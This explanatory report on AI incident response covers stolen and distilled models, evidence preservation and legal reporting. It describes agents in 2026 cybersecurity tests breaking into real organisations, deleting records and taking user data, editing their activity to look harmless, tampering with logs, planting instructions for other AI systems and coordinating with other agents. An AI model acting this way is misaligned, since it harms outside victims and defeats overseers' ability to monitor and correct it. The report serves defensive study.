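Testing a model on a few users first only helps if the company measures the behaviour that goes wrong. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It has since promised to add such tests and to hold back a release over bad behaviour even when the ratings look good.

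## What can still be contained once the weights have been copied?

Prompts, filters and rollbacks do not affect a stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's own machines. Revoking the thief's passwords prevents another break-in but leaves the copy intact. Deleting the original doesn't delete the copy, and it destroys the only version the company could test to learn what the thief has.

A thief who copied encrypted weights without the key cannot run the model. Changing the key on the company's own files does not protect the stolen copies, which still open with the old key. Staff have to find out whether the thief got the old key and, if not, destroy every copy of it once nothing else depends on it.

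### What a thief gains

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could earn much by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee also expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it.

The thief gains an unsupervised model that will help with surveillance, hacking or weapons once further training has removed its safeguards. Banerjee suggests that another government might pay $100 million or more for it, though perhaps much less if free open-weight models are only a few months behind. The most valuable target may be an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research, because a rival country could use it to catch up.

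Somebody who could read the weights could often read the research notes as well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that research know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Responders can look for terabytes of weights in the network logs, but a few stolen lines of code may leave no visible trace there. Until the access logs show otherwise, it seems safest to assume that the thief read everything the compromised account could open.

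### Stolen access, distillation and stolen weights

People use "stolen" and "leaked" for three different events, and a company can fully end only one of them by cutting off access.

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's report that they gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Despite Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, the model's files had not leaked. The group could send requests to a model running on someone else's servers, and Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach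 was humiliating*, noted that this was not a wholesale theft of the model.

Anthropic could therefore end the problem by revoking the access. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reports that it had done so by 28 April. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of effects on its core systems or beyond the contractor's environment. Detecting the access took longer than revoking it, and a reporter uncovered it, although Anthropic can log how people use its models and had few customers to monitor. Those logs should also have let Anthropic read what the group had asked for, which a company cannot do with a stolen copy.

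Criminals also steal access to hosted models and sell it. In this practice, known as LLMjacking, they take a company's login keys and let others use the model at the company's expense. Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day (cited in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

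Distillation means training a rival model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can close the accounts used to collect answers, but the companies keep what they already have. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as much harder to stop than direct collection.

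Models distilled to imitate another model typically perform significantly worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). But the studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024, and a company that trains on millions of good answers from the original may do better.

| Event | What the outsider has | What cutting access achieves | What the outsider keeps |
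|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | A working login | Ends the use | Whatever the model has already written or done |
| Distillation | A collection of answers | Stops direct collection, but not purchases from other users | The answers and any model trained on them |
| Copied weights | The model itself | Prevents another copy | A complete model, without the developer's filters or monitoring |

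A single intrusion can involve more than one of these. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached stored passwords and keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights" (summarised in David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks linked the attack to a group that sells stolen access to models. If its investigators had treated the incident only as stolen access, they might have stopped looking after revoking the credentials.

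A stolen copy of a model could be incomplete because part of the file is missing or because the model had not finished training. A file missing a third of its contents will not run, but a checkpoint saved halfway through training will, though less well than the finished model. A thief with enough chips could also continue the training. A company that reports a partial loss needs to know which of the two was stolen.

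### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights. Nothing published about the Fireworks breaches suggests that the weights involved came from a frontier model.

The best-known loss began in February 2023, when Meta started giving the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. By early March somebody had posted them online as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. The files had already left Meta with its permission, so there was no intruder to evict and no transfer out of its data centres to block. There was also no single server to shut down. RAND counted this leak as irreversible.

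The LLaMA leak is also a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do today. LLaMA was far weaker than current models, and Meta offered the next version for public download that July, whereas another company might lose a model it considered too dangerous to release.

A theft may have happened without anyone announcing it. RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, to define five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop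 skilled hackers working for a government. Those hackers would have good reasons to keep a theft quiet, and the company might not know it had happened.

RAND's study also leaves out how to limit the harm after a theft. The advice below is therefore based on some arithmetic and on analogies with other data thefts and with breaches like the one at Fireworks. No company has publicly tried this advice on a stolen frontier model.

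### How long a transfer takes

Transfer time is file size divided by connection speed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a decent home connection, it takes just over 22 hours to transfer. At 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, it takes about 13 minutes.

Suppose an alarm goes off once 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of the file, have left for an unfamiliar address.

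| Speed | Whole terabyte | Alarm goes off after | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 21 hours 7 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 12 minutes 40 seconds |

Staff have time to wake an expert and discuss what to do on the slower connection, but on the faster one the copy could finish within the time NIST suggests waiting before calling someone more senior. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts would be far too slow, because two complete copies could leave in that time. The first block therefore has to be automatic wherever a fast connection exists. A false alarm usually does little harm, since a legitimate transfer can be restarted.

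The file size is also less certain than the table implies. A larger model takes proportionally longer to copy, so three terabytes would need 40 minutes at the higher speed. But Brown and colleagues found in January 2026 that compression could cut the time needed to get a model's weights out of a closely watched data centre from months to days. Responders should therefore not conclude from a small outgoing volume that the thief has only part of the model.

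A company can give itself more time to stop a theft by limiting beforehand how fast the machines that hold the weights can send data out. At 3 megabits per second, transferring one terabyte would take about a month, yet a server could still send some 60,000 words of text every second. Images and video need much more bandwidth, so Brown and colleagues suggest producing them on different machines from those that hold the language model.

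The extra time gives the company more chances to notice the transfer. Brown and colleagues assume that the probability of detection is the same each day. If it were 5%, the company would have a 79% chance of catching a 30-day transfer before it finished, but only a 14% chance of catching a three-day one. In practice, a slower transfer may be harder to spot on any given day, which would reduce the benefit.

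### When files are still leaving

Staff should first block the outgoing transfer at the network and leave the machine on, because switching it off would erase memory they will want later. If the machine also serves customers, they can keep the product running by allowing traffic only to its normal destinations. A network block doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, so if the suspect has physical access, somebody also has to check the machines and the doors.

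Next, before repairing anything, staff should copy the network and access logs to a system the intruder cannot reach. An intruder with administrator access can delete logs, and many systems overwrite old ones automatically. The logs may be the only way to work out later how much of the model the intruder took.

Then they can trace how the weights got out. They need to know which account read the weights, from which machine, and whether that account or another has a second way out. This search is much shorter if few people could read the whole file. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require unrestricted reading of its full weights, so a company can let staff use the model without letting them copy it.

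Changing keys and passwords usually comes after that, as in CISA's guidance after the SolarWinds hack. Keys to other organisations' systems are an exception. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that its credentials were being misused. The next day, according to a notice that its customer Uber sent to state authorities, somebody used compromised credentials to read Uber's data in a storage environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off because the credentials were valid. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection that day. If Fireworks had told every customer on 6 October to disable the keys they had given it, Uber might have lost no data, though Fireworks may not have known by then which keys were at risk.

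The consequences continued for weeks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and on 29 October Cursor's extension marketplace served tampered software for about 11 hours. The companies have not confirmed that a single intrusion caused all of this. Still, these events are a good reason to change outward-facing keys at once, without waiting for the search to finish, and to check what other secrets were stored with the stolen data.

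The last step is to check whether the thief copied any other checkpoints. The thief may have first taken an older version, a smaller model that nobody was watching, or a version from before safety training, which would have no safeguards to remove. Staff should also confirm that nobody has altered the remaining weights.

Fireworks took several of these steps. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the November notice, lists revoked credentials, isolated systems and preserved logs. The company also temporarily disabled customers' self-service tools for uploading and downloading datasets, which closed one route for bulk data while leaving other services available. But in the second breach, on 24 October, the intruder came in through another company's cloud, which hosted Fireworks' development machines. A search for routes therefore has to include suppliers, even if that means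 waiting for them to answer.

### Should responders watch the thief first?

Whether to cut an intruder off or keep watching depends on the kind of theft. Watching is safest when somebody is using a hosted model without permission, because the company can see every request. It could also send the suspicious account to a weaker model, or filter its requests more strictly, while it works out who is behind it. But innocuous requests are weak evidence of what the users might do later. Bloomberg reported that the Mythos group avoided security tasks partly because these might have alerted Anthropic.

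While weights are still leaving, staff who watch the transfer instead of stopping it are betting that they have enough time to stop it later. Suppose they catch a one-terabyte transfer at 100 megabits per second when 5% has been copied. Waiting two more hours would bring the total to 14%, and a thief with a seventh of a model has very little, so the loss might seem acceptable if staff learn where the files are going. At 10 gigabits per second, the rest of the model would be copied within the first 15 minutes of the wait.

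Even the slow case depends on four things that staff rarely know at the start: that this is the only transfer, that the thief needs the whole terabyte, that the connection won't get faster, and that staff can cut it instantly. Unless they are confident of all four, blocking is the better default. They can often learn the destination from the logs anyway.

As in the earlier example of the contractor's account, watching an intruder is less risky after they have copied the last file, provided the company first moves its other checkpoints out of their reach. NIST's concerns about liability still apply, so staff should stop watching and close the account if the intruder could use it to reach other organisations.

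### When the copy has already gone

If the company discovers the theft days or months later, staff first need to establish which version of the model was copied, whether the thief has all of it, and whether the thief also got the encryption key. Their first answer may well be wrong. Fireworks initially had no evidence of access to customers' models, but about a month later it reported that some incomplete weights were affected.

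A company can recognise a stolen copy more easily if it has prepared. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy. Adding one to a single layer of a small model took a tenth of a second. They could still read the watermark without errors after brief further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. If the watermark survives, investigators could use it to learn which data centre a copy found online came from and roughly when.

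Reading a watermark requires the model's files. For a model that somebody offers as an online service, Banerjee suggests training it to give a recognisable answer to a secret passphrase, so that the developer can identify it by entering the passphrase. This would not help with a copy that a thief uses in private. The developer would also have to keep this hidden behaviour in its product secret and check it for side effects.

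The company should next assess what the copy can do by testing its own saved version with the safeguards removed, because the thief can remove them too. Testing the public product would make the theft look less dangerous than it is. The company should then compare the saved version with the best models that anyone can download. If those models can already do the same things, the theft adds little danger. If they are six months behind, the first six months matter most, and warnings should focus on what people can do in that time.

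The results also determine whom to warn, apart from any reports the law requires. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the makers of widely used software need to hear first. If it could help somebody make a biological weapon, companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on customers. Cloud companies might notice a new customer running a very large model of unknown origin, unless the thief uses a private data centre.

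A warning should include steps its recipients can take. After the Mythos episode, the California bulletin advised public bodies to fix critical flaws faster, divide up their networks and take unnecessary administrator pages off the internet. It gave this advice even though Anthropic had already revoked the access, because the model's abilities were a concern no matter who was using it. Much the same advice would apply, more urgently, if somebody had stolen the weights.

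Besides giving advice, the developer could give software makers priority access to its own copy of the stolen model, so that they can look for the flaws the thief would find with the other copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Software makers would need a head start, though, because finding a flaw is quicker than getting millions of people to install the fix.

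If the thief is using rented servers, the company should ask the host early and privately to freeze the files. The company may also learn from the frozen server whether anyone else has downloaded them. If the host refuses, the company may need help from the police or a court order.

The chances of containing a stolen model depend on who took it. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish it, since admitting to the theft would hurt it diplomatically, but a government can keep the copy on its own machines, where takedown requests will have no effect. A criminal who wants to sell the model has a reason to keep it scarce, so responders who act quickly might still find the only copy. An activist who wants everyone to have the model will publish it as widely as possible, as happened with LLaMA. Takedown requests would then make it harder for casual users to find, but anyone who had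 already downloaded it could post it again.

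## What evidence must be saved, and how is the full extent found?

A company can only learn how far a thief or an AI agent got from records. Responders can destroy those records while stopping the harm, and some disappear on their own within minutes, so staff have to start saving evidence before they know which parts will matter.

### Save first what disappears first

Computer crime investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, a rule they call the order of volatility. RFC 3227, guidelines that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2002, starts with the processor's short-term storage, followed by the machine's memory, running programs and network tables. Temporary files come next, then the disk, logs held on other machines, and finally the network's layout and archived backups. Under the guidelines, investigators should leave the machine on until they have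 finished collecting, and put collection ahead of analysis when they have to choose.

The same rule applies to an agent, with some additions. An agent's context is the text available to the model at a given moment: its instructions, its earlier output and the results from its tools. Many agents run their commands in a container, a small isolated environment that a company may create for one test and delete when the test ends.

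| Evidence | When it may disappear | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running machines and containers | When the machine stops or restarts | Running programs, open connections, keys in use |
| The agent's context and its own notes | When the run ends, or the software shortens the context | What the agent had in front of it at each step |
| Messages and files left on shared or outside systems | When anyone edits or removes them, including the agent | Links between runs, stolen material |
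| Tool and network logs | When the system overwrites them, after hours or months | What the agent did, when and to whom |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do | At the end of the run, unless the company stores them | The agent's stated reasons |
| Prompts, settings and network rules | The next time somebody changes them | What the agent was told and what it could reach |
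| The exact checkpoint, and records of its training | When staff overwrite or delete them | Whether the behaviour recurs, and perhaps why |

The context often sits on a different machine from the container, in the software that runs the agent, so freezing the container may not save it. It also changes during a long run, because the software condenses older text into a summary when the context grows too long. Anthropic (2026) studied a run in which its Mythos 5 model took 1,881 actions and the software condensed the context twice. Researchers went back to many points in the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly before the second condensing, but about 40% did shortly afterwards. The final context alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model would have answered a few hundred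 steps earlier.

Someone needs to copy a faulty setting before correcting it, because settings are often the first thing an engineer changes. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' prompt stated that they had no internet access, but the network settings allowed it. An investigator who saw only the prompt might conclude that the models had broken out of a sealed test, while one who saw only the network settings might conclude that they had permission to be online.

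Evidence on other people's websites can change too. In July 2026, an agent belonging to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, submitted harmful code to a public software project. When somebody challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Responders should save copies of such pages as soon as they find them. Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, so responders also need network records from a machine the agent could not alter.

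### Why running the model again is not enough

A company often can't reproduce the incident, even if it still has the checkpoint and the prompt. A model normally generates each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Even with the randomness switched off, small rounding differences between machines can change the result when two words are almost equally likely. The victim's systems will have changed as well, since it has probably repaired its server and replaced its passwords.

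One of the models in Anthropic's incidents, an internal research prototype, stopped attacking a company after identifying it as real. When researchers restarted the model from points in the saved transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. If Anthropic had lost the transcript and relied on reruns, it would have described an attack that went further than the real one.

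A rerun can also make an incident look less likely than it was. In AISI's tests, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol involved unauthorised actions. At that rate, an investigator who ran Sol ten more times would have about a 75% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

The checkpoint is still worth saving, because the transcript alone can mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). The models' written reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. By September, it had run further tests, including one that showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions one at a time. The copies judged 79%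 of the results to be evidence of a real system, but in the original run the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes its models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

These experiments required both the transcript and a working copy of the model that produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, as an outside investigator, asks to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A company can easily forget to save the training data in the first hours because nobody needs it to stop an agent, but without it the company may never find out whether training rewarded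 the behaviour.

### How to stop an agent without destroying the evidence

Most test agents run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Staff can pause a virtual machine, which preserves everything in its memory. If they pause it before cutting its network connection, no program on it can react to the disconnection. This prevents the problem in NIST's example, where malicious software wipes the disk when disconnected. Programs on other machines can still react, so staff should pause all the known agents at the same time.

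If staff cannot pause a machine, they should cut its network connection first and leave the power on while they copy the memory. An agent cut off from the network can still damage the machine it is on. If it starts deleting files, saving the disk may matter more than saving the memory, and pulling the plug becomes reasonable.

Once the machines are paused, staff have less need to hurry. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a machine with eight gigabytes of memory. Copying all of it at one gigabyte per second would take two hours and 40 minutes, but the company would lose only the use of the hardware during that time. Staff can start with the agents that reached outside systems. They should then take a snapshot of each disk before repairing or rebuilding anything, as OpenAI did when it preserved its software server's storage on 5 July.

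Responders also have to turn off automatic deletion. Research systems routinely discard finished containers, old logs and intermediate checkpoints to save space, and scheduled clean-up jobs will still run during an emergency unless someone stops them.

Each saved file needs a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was calculated. Hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 33 minutes at a read speed of 500 megabytes per second, so it makes sense to block changes to the file first. Staff should store the hashes separately from the files, because anyone who can change both a file and its hash can hide the change.

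A custody record lists who collected each item, when and where, who has handled it since, and how they stored it. If an AI agent examines the evidence, the record should list it too, and the agent should work on a read-only copy. RFC 3227 also recommends noting how far each machine's clock is from standard time. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. At that rate, a clock that was five minutes wrong could have put more than a dozen actions in the wrong place in the timeline.

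### Saved evidence can do harm

An evidence store may hold many working keys, along with attack software, stolen records and a checkpoint known to misbehave, so it would be an attractive target. Few people should be able to open it, and nobody should connect it to the research network. Anyone who runs the checkpoint needs a newly checked sandbox.

The owners of the keys should replace them straight away, but investigators should keep the old values. Matching credentials helped connect OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. Companies could compare keys more safely by exchanging hashes instead of the keys themselves.

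An AI system that reads saved text may follow harmful instructions planted in it. AISI's agents tried to plant instructions where they expected other AI systems to find and follow them. An AI reviewer searching such a transcript should therefore have no internet access and not be able to run anything it finds.

This also makes sharing evidence slow. In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company that ran the environments where Anthropic's incidents took place, wants companies to agree in advance how to share transcripts. That seems right, since a victim may need the part of a transcript about its own servers within hours, long before lawyers could negotiate an agreement.

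### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction within a company to stop deleting anything that might matter in a lawsuit or official investigation. In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be before anyone has complained. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (Robinson, 2026) explains how Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, might apply to agents' logs. The rule applies when a company should have kept the material, lost it because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't replace it. A court generally has to find that the loss harmed the other side before it orders a remedy, and it can impose the most serious penalties only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

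An honest mistake made during the emergency is therefore unlikely to bring the worst penalties. A company would find it much harder to explain why it let logs expire for weeks after learning that an agent had broken into another company. The rule does not require anyone to keep everything for ever, and Robinson notes that the usual tests of relevance and proportionality apply to agents' logs. He advises companies to decide beforehand how long to keep those logs and who is responsible for them.

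On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, asking it to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The categories include OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, its public statements and internal reviews, earlier break-ins by any of its models, and safety concerns raised about its testing. Another category covers notes that agents left "apparently for future versions" of themselves. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions if the matter went to court. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, which OpenAI is legally required to answer.

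Besides the machines the agents used, a hold this broad covers staff chats, meeting notes, drafts of the press statement and presumably the transcripts of any AI assistants that helped with the response. The hold came two weeks after OpenAI had disabled the agents' message repositories and begun rebuilding machines. OpenAI had evidently kept at least the messages, since METR and Redwood were later able to study them. If its responders had waited for a letter before saving anything, most of the evidence might have been gone by then.

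The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks. This request could conflict with preserving the evidence, because reproducing the incident in a sandbox would require much the same kind of test. A company in this position should ask the authorities before restarting the model, and can keep reading transcripts in the meantime.

### Promises to delete customers' data

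Developers often promise customers that they will delete conversations after a fixed time, and a hold on deletion can conflict with that promise. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended in September 2025. European data protection law also lets a company refuse a deletion request when it needs the data for a legal claim.

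Staff can limit a hold to the model version, dates and accounts involved, rather than keep every conversation after every incident. They can move that data to separate storage and delete it when the hold ends. They should also tell customers in advance that a hold can delay the usual deletion. Some business customers pay for the developer to store nothing, so there may be no log to save. The developer then has to ask the customer to preserve its own records.

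A transcript can contain data that the agent took from somebody else. The 2026 incidents happened in tests, on machines that Anthropic says had no access to its customers' data, but in the most serious of the July cases Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's records. That company might reasonably want Anthropic to delete any of its data that remained, although that data is also the best evidence of what the agent took. One solution is to give the company a full copy of the transcript, remove the personal details from the version investigators use every day, and lock away the original.

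### How Hugging Face read 17,000 events in hours

Once the logs are saved, investigators have to read them. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion, which would have taken one person about seven working weeks to review at one minute each. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days.

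Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider.

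Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready before an incident, which is good advice for any company that an agent might attack. A developer investigating its own agents has an easier task because it can run its models without the public filters, though it should avoid using the model under investigation. The developer could also help a victim by arranging access to a model that will analyse attack logs.

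The later reconstruction, quoted by Schneier, grouped the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters and matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. It showed that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to the test's challenges and solutions, and that the only customer records they had read were technical data about search queries. A company with good logs can therefore reassure most of its customers and identify the few it needs to warn.

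The speed is Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody has published a comparison with a manual review. The reconstruction also covers only the actions the company could recover.

### Searching old tests for other intrusions

The incident that sets off an alarm may not be the only one. Anthropic and AISI both found more incidents by reading records that nobody had examined closely before.

| Search | Records searched | What it found | Time from the first known activity to discovery | What prompted it |
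|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 141,006 test runs | Six runs that broke into three organisations | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Runs that the July search had missed | One more run, from January | Six to eight months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI, July 2026 | 122 test runs | Ten runs with 19 unauthorised actions | Three days | An alert about outgoing data |

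All of Anthropic's cases came from exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. Irregular built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic started its search on 23 July and had found the three July cases by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

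Anthropic could search so far back because it generally stores its test transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, it would have lost the January run by early May. Text is also cheap to store. At one megabyte each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched would fill about 481 terabytes, which is modest for a company that stores many checkpoints of a terabyte or more. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping transcripts of agents that can use tools. Staff could delete memory copies much sooner if no legal hold applies.

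The first search missed the January run because its list of tests with possible internet access was incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, partly to disclose the incidents quickly. The wider search started from a much larger collection, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude for closer review.

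Starting with network addresses was wise, because they don't depend on the model's own account, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated references to a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but a weak test, because a search that missed 30% of incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. A company could measure its search better by hiding a hundred transcripts of invented intrusions among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

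A known incident can also turn out to be worse than first reported. Anthropic's July account of the most serious case described stolen credentials and access to a database. Its September account added that the model had downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Early notices to victims should therefore describe what the company has found so far, without suggesting that the findings are complete.

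### One contractor, three developers

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. Two days after Anthropic notified it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same kind of exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. OpenAI's announcement doesn't date the break-in, so the delay is unknown. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Meta model also broke into a real company with the same name as a fictional one, after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access.

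One developer's search of its transcripts exposed a problem at two competitors. A developer that finds a fault in a shared testing environment should immediately ask the contractor who else used it, and the contractor should search every client's runs.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why nobody had noticed the incidents. A typical assessment involves thousands of simulations and has to be finished within about 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 complete transcripts chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and someone who read only the opening of each would almost certainly see none. Ordinary security software does not help much either, because the models are supposed to attack something, so nearly everything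 they do looks suspicious.

As with live alerts, the traffic's destination is a more useful clue than its content. Irregular's account, which concentrates on the most serious case, traces the problem to a single scenario. But Anthropic's three July incidents each came from a different scenario, so a search limited to one scenario would have missed two of them. Investigators should look for every test with the same network fault, whatever its scenario.

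### How AISI found ten runs from one alert

AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, an old one and a new one, to compare the networks. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Over the following hours and days, they scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically, and experts reviewed them by hand.

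The alert had come from one agent, but the review found unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in the single run with Sol. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not separate incidents. It found no resulting harm. People could check the software's findings because there were only 122 runs, but the same check would be impossible with 481 million.

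Some of the runs were connected. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The Sol agent used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An investigator who read only Sol's transcript would have seen the token but not where it came from. To trace it, staff had to search the other runs for it, including runs of other developers' models. OpenAI, Sol's developer, could not have done that from its own records, and it learned of the incident only when AISI told it on 3 August.

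## Whom must the company notify by law, and when does the clock start?

A company that loses its weights, or whose model breaks into someone else's servers, may owe reports to several authorities with different deadlines. Some rules apply specifically to AI developers, and others to any company that suffers a security breach. Each rule covers a particular kind of harm, such as physical injury, exposed personal data or losses for investors, so even an alarming incident may not require a report under any of them.

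### Eight rules compared

Three US state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The other four rules apply to a company because of the data it holds, the services it runs or the shares it has sold to the public.

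| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Required content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation |
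| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Date, why it qualifies, short description | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
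| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, Article 33 | In force since 2018 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | National data protection authority | Nature and scale, likely consequences, remedies, a contact | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
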